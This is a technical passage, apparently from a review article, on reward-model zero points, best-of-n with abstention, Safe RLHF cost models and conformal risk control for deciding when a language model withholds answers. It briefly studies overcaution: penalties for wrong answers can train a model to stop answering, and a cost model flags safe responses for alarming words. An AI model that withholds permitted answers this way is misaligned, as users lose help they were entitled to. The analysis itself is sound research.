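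Developers can also move the zero by accident when they prepare the data. Rho and Lee warn against balancing the dataset when rejections are rare or very common. Discarding half of the rejections, for example, doubles the odds of choosing any response over rejecting them all, which adds 0.69 to every score. This is a global offset, so a developer who knows what fraction was discarded can subtract it. Rho and Lee recommend treating the rejection rate as information. A very high rate suggests the language model needs more training before anyone samples from it, and a very low rate means an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

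Even with careful data collection, raters' standards can change. Voters judged both answers bad in 17.0% of the Chatbot Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), and this share had risen over time. The study tests whether changes in the prompts, the models and the site's interface explain the rise, and attributes the remainder to more demanding voters. A reward model trained on old votes would then be too lenient for current users. If standards have risen equally for all tasks, applying the same correction to every score is enough. If they have risen more for code than for poems, a single correction will leave the zero too low for code, too high for poems, or both.

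### Best-of-n with a fallback

With a zero built into the score, a best-of-n system can show the best response only if its score is positive, and otherwise abstain, for example by handing the question to a person.

The previous section showed, with an assumed error rate of 5%, that a larger n gives unacceptable responses more chances to be accepted. The effect depends on how often the language model produces acceptable ones. Rho and Lee first hold the number of acceptable responses in the sample fixed. Adding an unacceptable response then either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with an unacceptable response that the reward model has overrated, so the probability of a false acceptance cannot fall. A larger sample also tends to contain more acceptable responses, which lowers that probability, but such responses are rare on hard prompts.

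A simple case shows both effects. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are acceptable, and let $q$ be the share of unacceptable responses that wrongly receive a positive score. Assume, generously, that every acceptable response gets a positive score and outscores every unacceptable one. A false acceptance then requires that all n responses are unacceptable and that at least one has a positive score:

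$$P_{\text{FA}}(n) = (1-p)^n\left[1 - (1-q)^n\right].$$

With $q$ at 5%, the probabilities are:

| Share of acceptable responses | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 33.7% | 80.6% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Drawing more samples quickly removes the danger on the easy prompt. On the prompt where 2% of responses are acceptable, the danger grows until the sample is large enough to contain a good response. On the impossible prompt, the danger keeps growing as more samples are drawn.

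Rho and Lee respond by raising the cutoff with n. They collect the scores of responses to hard prompts, where nearly all responses should be unacceptable. Let $F(t)$ be the share of these scores at or below $t$. A single response stays at or below zero with probability $F(0)$, and the highest of n independent scores stays at or below $t$ with probability $[F(t)]^n$. They choose the cutoff $\tau_n$ so that the best of n is no more likely to pass than a single response was with a cutoff of zero:

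$$[F(\tau_n)]^n = F(0), \qquad \tau_n = F^{-1}\left(F(0)^{1/n}\right).$$

Suppose that 5% of the scores on hard prompts are positive, so $F(0) = 0.95$. For n = 32, $0.95^{1/32}$ is 0.9984, so the cutoff moves from the 95th percentile to the 99.84th. About one response in 620 passes, and the probability that at least one of the 32 passes is again 5%. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the cutoff rose from 0.260 for four responses to 0.380 for eight, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

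They combine these cutoffs with early stopping in a method called best of mini-N in-loop. With a budget of 32 responses in two batches, it works as follows:

1. Generate 16 responses and find the best.
2. Return it if its score is above $\tau_{16}$.
3. Otherwise generate 16 more and find the best of all 32.
4. Return it if its score is above $\tau_{32}$, and abstain if it is not.

Checking twice weakens the guarantee slightly. The first batch fails with probability $F(0)$, and the second then fails with probability $F(0)^{1/2}$, so the probability of passing on a hard prompt is $1 - F(0)^{1.5}$. In the example, this is 7.4% instead of 5%.

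The larger weakness is how Rho and Lee identify hard prompts. They generate 150 responses to each candidate prompt and count those with a positive score. They call the prompt hard if a statistical test, at the 1% level, rules out that 5% or more of its responses are acceptable, which requires that at most one of the 150 scores be positive. But the scores come from the reward model whose errors the cutoff is supposed to control. If the model overrates most responses to a prompt, the prompt will not count as hard, and its errors will never enter $F$. The rising cutoff therefore corrects for the luck of repeated sampling but not for a reward level that is wrong across a whole prompt. Correcting for that requires a cutoff based on labelled outcomes, such as the conformal cutoffs in the next section.

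The test also makes the cutoff hard to estimate. If at most one score in 150 is positive, then at most about one score in 4,800 passes the cutoff for 32 responses. Unless the developer has collected many thousands of scores on hard prompts, the estimated cutoff will depend on a handful of extreme values.

### Rho and Lee's test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated raters. They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to write positive film reviews. They had the model write two continuations for each of 12,000 negative reviews from the film site IMDb. A separate sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and they defined any score above zero as acceptable. To imitate a rater, they added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a zero that stood for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the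 highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

On a test set of 1,000 prompts, ordinary best-of-n with a cutoff of zero produced 104 false acceptances at n = 1 and 210 at n = 32, although the average quality of the selected responses improved. The rising cutoff with two batches of 16 produced 63 false acceptances, 70% fewer than ordinary best-of-n at n = 32.

| Budget of 32 responses | Cutoff of zero | Rising cutoff, two batches |
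|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Precision (share of passed responses that are acceptable) | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Recall (share of acceptable responses that pass) | 95.4% | 65.7% |
| Mean reward from the classifier | 0.486 | 0.466 |

Rho and Lee emphasise the small fall in mean reward, from 0.486 to 0.466, but the fall in recall is a much larger drawback. The rising cutoff prevented 147 false acceptances but withheld an additional 474 acceptable responses, or about three for every error it prevented. That may be worthwhile for a medical service but not for a tool that drafts emails. The rates are more reliable than the counts, because the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe 1,000 test prompts.

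To save time, they also tried the two batches with the cutoff left at zero. The average time per prompt fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds with no loss of recall, but there were 225 false acceptances.

The experiment shows that the error from repeated sampling is real and that a higher cutoff reduces it. But it does not test the main advantage of the outside option. In the simulation, rejecting everything had a value of zero on every prompt, so $C(x)$ never varied. The reward model had no prompt-dependent standard to learn, so Rho and Lee's results cannot show whether a reward model would learn one from human ratings.

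The simulated raters also followed the model's assumptions exactly, with independent Gumbel errors and a fixed standard. The errors were large compared with the range of the scores, so the choices were noisy. Even when both continuations had the lowest possible score, a simulated rater rejected them only 58% of the time. Careful human raters might be more consistent, and a reward model trained on their choices might make fewer errors. But a classifier can read a review's sentiment directly from its words, whereas a wrong dose of medicine may look exactly like a correct one.

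### A labelled zero for harm

Developers working on safety had already built a zero into a score by labelling each response separately. The main example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The helpfulness model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, with no meaningful zero. For the cost model, crowdworkers first label each response as safe or unsafe, safe meaning that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then say which of two responses is more harmful.

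The cost model $C(x,y)$ learns from both kinds of answer. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(s_w C(x,y_w)\right) + \log\sigma\left(s_l C(x,y_l)\right)\right].$$

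The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both costs. The second term is lower when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones. A safe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is −2 and 2.13 if its cost is +2, so adding a constant to every cost can now change the loss.

Dai and colleagues show that the label term is also a Bradley–Terry loss. They imagine a virtual response $y_0$ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling a response unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$, and labeling it safe amounts to judging it less harmful, which has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. The virtual response has the same role as Rho and Lee's outside option, but crowdworkers judge each real response against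 it separately, so a paraphrase alongside the real response cannot shift the boundary.

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the crowdworkers' label for 95.6% of responses in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Before the second and third rounds, researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, which may have made the later data harder. The cost model correctly identified the more harmful of two responses only 74% to 76% of the time, so it was better at separating safe responses from unsafe ones.

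### Why the multiplier needs the right level

Dai and colleagues use the cost model to limit harm during training. They maximise the mean helpfulness reward while keeping the mean cost at or below a limit $\ell$. A common way to solve this problem is to introduce a positive multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how heavily costs count against rewards. Training then alternates between two steps.

In the policy step, the language model learns from the combined reward $R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)$. Adding a constant $k$ to every cost subtracts $\lambda k$ from every combined reward. This is a constant shift, so for a given $\lambda$ it does not change the expected update.

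The second step adjusts the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda \left(\bar C - \ell\right),$$

where $\bar C$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the mean cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ grows and harm counts for more in the next policy step. If the mean is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and training concentrates on helpfulness. Here the constant does not cancel. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a mean cost one point below the limit, the multiplier falls by about 4%. Adding two points to every cost puts the mean one point above the limit, and the multiplier rises by about 4% instead. A wrong zero therefore affects the policy indirectly, because after many such steps the policy trains on a different balance between helpfulness and harm.

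The multiplier can tolerate more error in the zero point than a fallback can, however, because it depends only on the mean cost over all prompts. Per-prompt offsets that average to zero do not affect it. A cost model that is too strict about chemistry and equally lenient about finance could still produce the right multiplier if both topics are equally common. The same model would make errors on both topics if a developer used it to filter individual responses.

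In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) show that a small shift in the zero can have a large effect. They solve the same constrained problem without reinforcement learning, and the slope they use to adjust the multiplier is likewise the limit minus the mean cost. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with the *Safe RLHF* evaluation method.

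| Multiplier | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

With the mean cost limited to zero, a multiplier of 0.4 is the better choice because it meets the limit and gives the higher reward. If every cost were one point higher, the same model's mean cost would rise from -0.58 to 0.42 and violate the limit. A developer would then have to accept a less helpful model, even though no response had become more harmful.

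Meeting the limit on average also doesn't ensure that individual responses meet it. At a multiplier of 0.4, the costs had a standard deviation of 16.7, so even with a mean just below zero, a large share of responses could have positive costs. Dai and colleagues first wrote the condition for every response to every prompt, but replaced it with a condition on the mean because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of all possible responses.

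They also tightened the limit from zero in the first round to −3 in the second and third. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. The method clearly reduced harm, but measuring the reduction required the crowdworkers' labels, because a mean cost of −3 does not correspond to any known rate of harmful responses.

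### Cutoffs inside a reward

A cutoff can also be part of the reward. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released a few months before *Safe RLHF*, are an early example. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and converted their outputs to a scale from 0 to 1. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the response's safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

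This rule makes the level of the safety score matter even among responses to one prompt. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9, but if its safety score drops to 0.14, its reward drops to 0.14 too. A small constant shift in the safety scores can therefore move some responses across the cutoff but not others, which changes their order. Meta standardised the combined rewards afterwards, but this could not restore the original order.

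To make the cutoff meaningful, Meta trained Llama 2's safety model on comparisons and with an additional loss. The loss gave the score a zero by teaching the model to separate responses labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. With a cutoff of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe responses that the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta also checked the cutoff of 0.15 on labelled test data. It caught only 55% of the unsafe responses, but 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

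Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a cutoff in a different way. They replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the mean cost exceeds the limit. This removes the multiplier update but still requires the right level, since a constant added to every cost can switch the penalty on or off. They also apply the penalty to single responses in best-of-n, where the system selects the response with the highest value of

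$$R(x,y) - \lambda \max\left(C(x,y) - \ell,\, 0\right).$$

Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this version can return a different response when every cost for a prompt shifts by the same amount, because it penalises only cost above a limit. Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, the limit is zero and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 5. A's total is −2 and B's is 2, so the system returns B. If both costs fall by two points, neither response is penalised and the system returns A. Subtracting five times the cost without a cutoff would favour B in both cases.

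### Can comparisons outweigh the labels?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the *Safe RLHF* loss can put the zero in the wrong place. When crowdworkers compare two safe responses, they must mark one as more harmful, and the loss then pushes that response's cost up. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K$ safety labels but $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels as $K$ grows.

Their example has a very safe response with its cost fixed at $C_1 = -0.9$ and a slightly more harmful response, also labelled safe, with cost $C_2$. They set $N = K(K-1)/2$ comparisons between the two against $K$ labels for the second response:

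$$\mathcal{L}(C_2) = -N \log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\left(1 + e^{C_2 - C_1}\right).$$

At $C_2 = 0.1$ the right-hand side is about 2, which is the value of $N/K$ for five responses. So with five responses, the loss is lowest when the second response has a slightly positive cost, and the cost model marks it as unsafe even though it is labeled safe. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, so this would be a real risk if the example matched their loss.

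It does not match, because the published loss counts labels differently. Each pair in the *Safe RLHF* data has labels for both responses, so a response's label is counted once for every comparison it appears in. With $N$ labels and $N$ comparisons, the condition becomes $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2)$, so $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$. The response stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are.

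The same reasoning covers a full set of $K$ responses. Among the responses labelled safe, the one with the highest cost, $C$, appears in $K-1$ pairs. A comparison with another safe response pushes its cost up with a strength of at most one half, because the other response's cost is no higher. A comparison with an unsafe response pushes its cost down, provided crowdworkers never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. Its label also pushes its cost down $K-1$ times, each time with strength $\sigma(C)$. The upward and downward pushes can balance only if $\sigma(C)$ is at most one half, which means that $C$ is zero or lower. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that unsafe responses have costs of zero or higher.

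Reweighting therefore answers the objection as Pandit and colleagues state it. A developer whose software counts each label only once can multiply the label term by $K-1$, and the published loss already has this balance. However, the argument assumes that the cost model can fit every training response freely, and it does not cover responses the model has never seen.

Pandit and colleagues found much more serious errors on new responses. They took 1,000 responses from a model trained with *Safe RLHF*, scored them with two cost models and asked human experts to check the responses each model passed. Their own cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, passed 786 responses, of which the experts confirmed 714 as safe. The *Safe RLHF* cost model passed only 94, of which the experts confirmed 86, so it must have given positive costs to at least 628 safe responses. Pandit and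 colleagues' examples of this error include a warning that social engineering is dangerous and unethical. They conclude that the *Safe RLHF* cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning.

These results show that a labelled zero can be accurate on test data from the same source and badly wrong elsewhere, but they do not show that the comparisons caused the failure, because the two cost models also differed in their starting language models and training data. Pandit and colleagues had deliberately included safe responses with sensitive words among their 2,500 training examples. A cost model trained on those examples with both labels and comparisons might have done equally well.

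The evidence on whether to drop comparisons is mixed. Human raters judged Pandit and colleagues' final model less harmful than the *Safe RLHF* model in 677 of 1,172 cases and more harmful in 455, but the two models differed in their penalty as well as their cost model. When Dai and colleagues replaced their own cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels, training with it reduced harm much less. Comparisons help distinguish mildly harmful responses from severely harmful ones, which yes-or-no labels do not.

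## The case for calibrating the cutoff and leaving the score alone

The outside option and the safety labels in *Safe RLHF* both build a meaningful zero into the score during training. A developer can instead leave the score alone and calibrate only the cutoff. The finished system answers a sample of prompts, people label each answer right or wrong, and the developer picks a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a target. This works wherever the score's zero lies. The labels measure the error rate directly, and a stricter target requires a new cutoff but no retraining.

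A cutoff read straight off the sample is slightly too lenient. Suppose a developer labels 200 answers and picks the most lenient cutoff that lets through ten wrong ones, or 5% of the sample. On new prompts, the expected rate of such errors is 11 in 201, or 5.5%, because the developer tuned the cutoff to the sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that removes this bias.

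### How conformal risk control sets the cutoff

The rule requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new case is equally likely. A developer who draws 200 prompts at random from the same traffic, labels 199 and deploys the system on the last one meets this condition, but one who labels last year's prompts may not. The rule does not require the score to be accurate.

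It works for any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never rises as the cutoff gets stricter. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $n$ labelled cases at strictness $\lambda$. The developer picks the most lenient setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. The second term counts the unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system shows a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the condition is that the number of wrong answers shown in the sample, plus one, is at most $(n+1)\alpha$.

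Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, turn this into a short algorithm:

1. Fix the model, the sampling method and the score.
2. Run the system on $n$ prompts, label each answer, and record its uncertainty score, which is higher for less trustworthy answers. For a reward model, this is the reward with its sign reversed.
3. Compute $j = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, rounding down.
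4. Sort the uncertainty scores of the wrong answers from lowest to highest and put the cutoff at the $j$-th.
5. Show a new answer only if its uncertainty is strictly below the cutoff.

If $j$ is zero, the system withholds everything, and if the sample has fewer than $j$ wrong answers, it shows everything.

With 199 labelled cases and a target of 5%, $j$ is 10. The cutoff is the tenth-lowest uncertainty score among the wrong answers, so nine wrong answers in the sample pass.

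To see why this works, suppose each of the 200 cases (the 199 labelled ones and the new one) takes a turn as the new case while the other 199 set the cutoff. We rank all the wrong answers from least to most uncertain. When one of the first ten takes its turn, the tenth wrong answer among the rest sets the cutoff and is more uncertain, so the system shows the answer being tested. When a later wrong answer takes its turn, the first ten are all still in the sample, so the cutoff is below its uncertainty and the system withholds it. At most ten of the 200 turns therefore end in an error. Exchangeability makes the real new case equally likely to be any of the 200, so the system shows a wrong answer with probability at most 10/200, or 5%.

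The argument applies to a prompt and everything the system does with it as one unit, so the system can include best-of-n sampling. If a developer calibrates the cutoff on labeled answers that best-of-32 selected, the cutoff accounts for the luck of repeated sampling, as Rho and Lee's rising cutoff did. It also accounts for prompts on which the reward model overrates every response.

### What offsets do to a calibrated cutoff

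Adding 100 to every reward lowers every uncertainty score by 100. The cutoff, which is the tenth-lowest score among the wrong answers, also falls by 100, so each new answer stays on the same side of it. Doubling the scores or applying any other increasing transformation doesn't change any decisions either. But the same transformation must apply to both labelled and new cases, so a new reward model needs a new cutoff.

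Per-prompt offsets also preserve the guarantee, because the proof does not depend on where the scores come from. But these offsets change how answers to different prompts rank against each other, and a shared cutoff relies on that ranking. If half of a system's prompts were like the news summary in the first section and half like the medicine dose, with the same scores, a calibrated cutoff would meet the 5% target by withholding the good summaries along with the wrong doses.

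Chen and Li give a formula for the cost in a simple case, where the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_W$ be the shares of right and wrong answers before filtering, and let $d$ be the gap between the two means in standard deviations. If the system shows wrong answers on a share $\alpha$ of prompts, it shows right answers on a share

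$$R = \pi_R\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/\pi_W) + d\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose 70% of answers are right and the gap is two standard deviations. Normally distributed offsets unrelated to correctness widen both distributions without moving their means, so $d$ shrinks:

| Spread of the per-prompt offsets | Wrong answers shown | Right answers shown | Right answers withheld |
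|---|---|---|---|
| No offsets | 5% | 59.4% | 10.6% |
| Same as the score's own spread | 5% | 47.1% | 22.9% |
| Twice the score's own spread | 5% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| Score carries no information | 5% | 11.7% | 58.3% |

Calibration holds the first column of percentages constant and does not affect the others. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes this as "calibration is not discrimination." It notes that someone who already had the test labels could find the same boundary with a raw threshold, so the benefit of the conformal rule is that a developer can set the threshold before deployment. A low calibration error also doesn't show that a score is useful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a predictor has zero calibration error if it assigns every answer the average probability of being right.

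Labels can also improve how a score ranks answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of deciding which answers to show when the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answers trivia questions. The first asked the model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting score on 500 labelled answers. The second trained a separate selector on 8,000 labelled answers, then applied the same calibration step. The selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

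### Errors among all prompts and errors among answers shown

The guarantee so far concerns marginal risk, the share of all prompts on which the system shows a wrong answer. Users see only the answers the system shows, so they may care more about selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the last row of the table, the system shows wrong answers on 5% of prompts and right answers on 11.7%, so its marginal risk is 5% but its selective risk is 30%. A system can meet any marginal target by answering rarely, even if it is often wrong when it does answer.

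Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, is harder to control because it can rise when the cutoff gets stricter. If a system shows ten answers and two are wrong, its selective risk is 20%. A stricter cutoff that removes five of the right answers raises it to 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses that behave this way. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore develops a separate method for selective risk, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows.

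Another solution is to choose a batch of answers together. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the expected share of false acceptances in the batch. They first train a predictor of whether an answer is acceptable, then set aside $n$ labelled cases for calibration. For each new answer they compute a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unacceptable calibration answers that score at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

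A small p-value means that few unacceptable answers score so well. The system uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, to choose which of the $m$ new answers to show. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and shows the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values.

The procedure can be read as estimating how many errors a list of answers contains. With 199 calibration cases, 100 new answers and a target of 5%, if no unacceptable calibration answer scores as high as the ten best new answers, each of the ten has a p-value of at most 1/200. Multiplying 1/200 by the 100 new answers gives an estimate of half an error, which is 5% of ten, so the system shows all ten. If only nine new answers score above every unacceptable calibration answer, half an error is more than 5% of nine, so the system shows none unless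 a longer list meets the target.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and on reports for chest X-rays. A few hundred labelled cases were enough to keep the share of false acceptances at or below the target. At a 5% target, the procedure showed about half of the acceptable trivia answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. They also tried treating the model's own estimate that its answer was true as a calibrated probability, showing answers rated above 95% for a 5% target. With this rule, the share of false acceptances exceeded the target, and fewer acceptable answers were shown.

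Without a batch, a developer can test a fixed list of cutoffs and keep one only if the labels rule out a selective risk above the target. Chen and Li calculate that a developer needs at least 44 accepted answers in the sample, even if all of them are right, to certify a selective risk of 10% with 90% confidence from a list of ten cutoffs.

### How much a system must withhold

If the underlying model is often wrong, no score and no cutoff can reach a low selective risk without withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let $\mu$ be the share of all answers that are wrong and $p$ the share that the system shows. Wrong answers among those shown make up at most $\alpha p$ of all prompts. Wrong answers among those withheld make up at most $1-p$, because at worst every withheld answer is wrong. Together these must cover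 all the wrong answers, so $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

If 30% of answers are wrong and the target is 5% wrong among those shown, the system must withhold at least 0.25/0.95, or 26%, of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let the system show all 700 right answers and 36 of the 300 wrong ones, and withhold 264. Any real score ranks the answers less well, so the system must withhold more.

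A developer can use the bound to check whether a target is realistic before any calibration. Kotte measured error rates for six open-weight models on eight datasets. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the five models included in the average were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of answers. The strongest of three calibration methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. A larger model helps because it lowers $\mu$. On one task of finding names in text, the minimum share of answers withheld at a 10% target fell from 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model.

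### Training for correctness, then calibrating

Chen and Li built a complete system, Tail-CRC, on this division of labour. Their models solve mathematics problems within a fixed token budget, so an attempt can end in a right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer if the tokens run out. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, the original models left 88% to 99% of problems unanswered. Budget forcing inserts a marker that ends the reasoning early and leaves room for an answer. On the DAPO problem set, it raised Qwen3-8B's right answers from 7.6% to 28.6%, but also raised its wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%.

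Tail-CRC first trains the model under budget forcing, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Training took 50 updates on 400 problems and used group-mean advantages. Chen and Li then freeze the model and compute an uncertainty score by averaging the highest 10% of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens written after the reasoning ends. Finally, they calibrate the cutoff on labelled problems for a target marginal risk of 6.5%. With 300 labelled problems, $j$ is 19, so 18 wrong answers in the sample pass.

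The reward gives wrong answers 0 instead of a penalty, because a penalty can teach the model to stop answering. If four attempts in a group give wrong answers and the other four run out of tokens, scoring wrong answers −1 and unfinished attempts 0 makes the mean reward −0.5. Each unfinished attempt then gets an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, all eight attempts have zero advantage. On average, the penalty favours unfinished attempts on any prompt where fewer than half of the submitted answers are right, since one half is the break-even confidence for this penalty.

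Calibration had the following effect on the shares of all problems for which Qwen3-8B submitted right and wrong answers. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems not used in training, and Chen and Li calibrated on each problem set separately.

| Problems and budget | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 41.4% | 18.9% | 33.9% | 7.1% |
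| DAPO, 8K | 57.5% | 26.4% | 39.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 5.8% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 6.5% |

On Omni-MATH at 4K, wrong submissions fell from 30.3% to 5.8%, but right ones also fell, from 29.3% to 16.7%. About 26% of the answers that the system still submitted were wrong, so a 6.5% marginal target can look weak to a user. On DAPO at 4K, the result missed the target by 0.6 points, which is consistent with the guarantee because it holds only on average. When Chen and Li repeated the 4K calibration on 2,000 random splits of each problem set, the mean rate of wrong submissions was 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

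The choice of score mattered a great deal, because summing the negative log-probabilities instead of averaging them made long answers look uncertain, and long answers were often right. For one 4-billion-parameter model on DAPO, when a wrong answer was randomly paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher summed uncertainty only 11% of the time. A calibrated cutoff on that score would still meet its target, but mostly by withholding right answers.

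Chen and Li also trained versions of the 8B model with penalties for wrong answers, then gave each version its own calibrated cutoff. The table shows the results at 4K. The net score is the percentage of right submissions minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Training reward | DAPO right / wrong, uncalibrated | DAPO net, calibrated | Omni-MATH right / wrong, uncalibrated | Omni-MATH net, calibrated |
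|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.4 / 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.3 / 30.3 | 10.8 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8 / 15.6 | 21.8 | 23.0 / 29.0 | 7.0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4 / 10.2 | 19.6 | 25.0 / 19.7 | 8.3 |
| Penalty of 1, may decline | 33.4 / 18.2 | 21.2 | 20.0 / 21.0 | 8.3 |

The penalties reduced wrong answers, but they also removed right answers that calibration could not restore. Correctness-only training had the highest net score in all twelve comparisons at 4K, including those at a second target of 10%. The evidence is strong on DAPO and weaker on Omni-MATH, where the lead over the penalty of 1 was only 0.3 points at the 10% target. At 8K on Omni-MATH, the calibrated model with a penalty of 1 kept four percentage points more right answers than Tail-CRC. Each penalty version was trained only once. On Omni-MATH at 4K, the original model with budget forcing and a calibrated cutoff came within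 0.2 points of Tail-CRC, so training had added many right answers, but the score could separate few of them from wrong ones.

### Averages over prompts and samples

A 5% average error rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of prompt. If 90% of prompts are everyday questions with a 3% error rate and 10% are medical questions with a 23% error rate, the average is 5%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single cutoff exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted moderately after calibration.

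One proposed remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each group of questions, such as a subject at one level of difficulty, and to use broader groups where labels are scarce. On a test of school science questions, two models with separate cutoffs stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single cutoff. On a harder test, one model withheld every answer and the other still slightly exceeded the limit. Separate cutoffs also correct for offsets that are constant within a group, but nobody can collect enough labels to calibrate a cutoff for every prompt.

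The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, and a developer has only one. With 199 cases and a 5% target, the cutoff's true error rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a rate of 6.5% would not be unusual. Larger samples reduce this variation. For a 1% limit on false positives, *ConformalGuard* recommends at least 1,000 labelled legitimate examples, because cutoffs set with 100 met the limit on average but often exceeded it in individual draws.

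### When the population changes

Once prompts stop resembling the labelled sample, exchangeability fails and the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Chen and Li's cutoff from DAPO let through every valid answer that their 4B model gave on Omni-MATH, and wrong submissions reached 9.8% at 4K and 12.8% at 8K against a target of 6.5%. Kotte found that targets were violated in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. Fresh labels from the new population restore the guarantee. Chen and Li put the cost of 300 mathematics calibration problems at $0.73 for the 8B model, but reference answers already existed. Expert labels for medical advice would cost far more.

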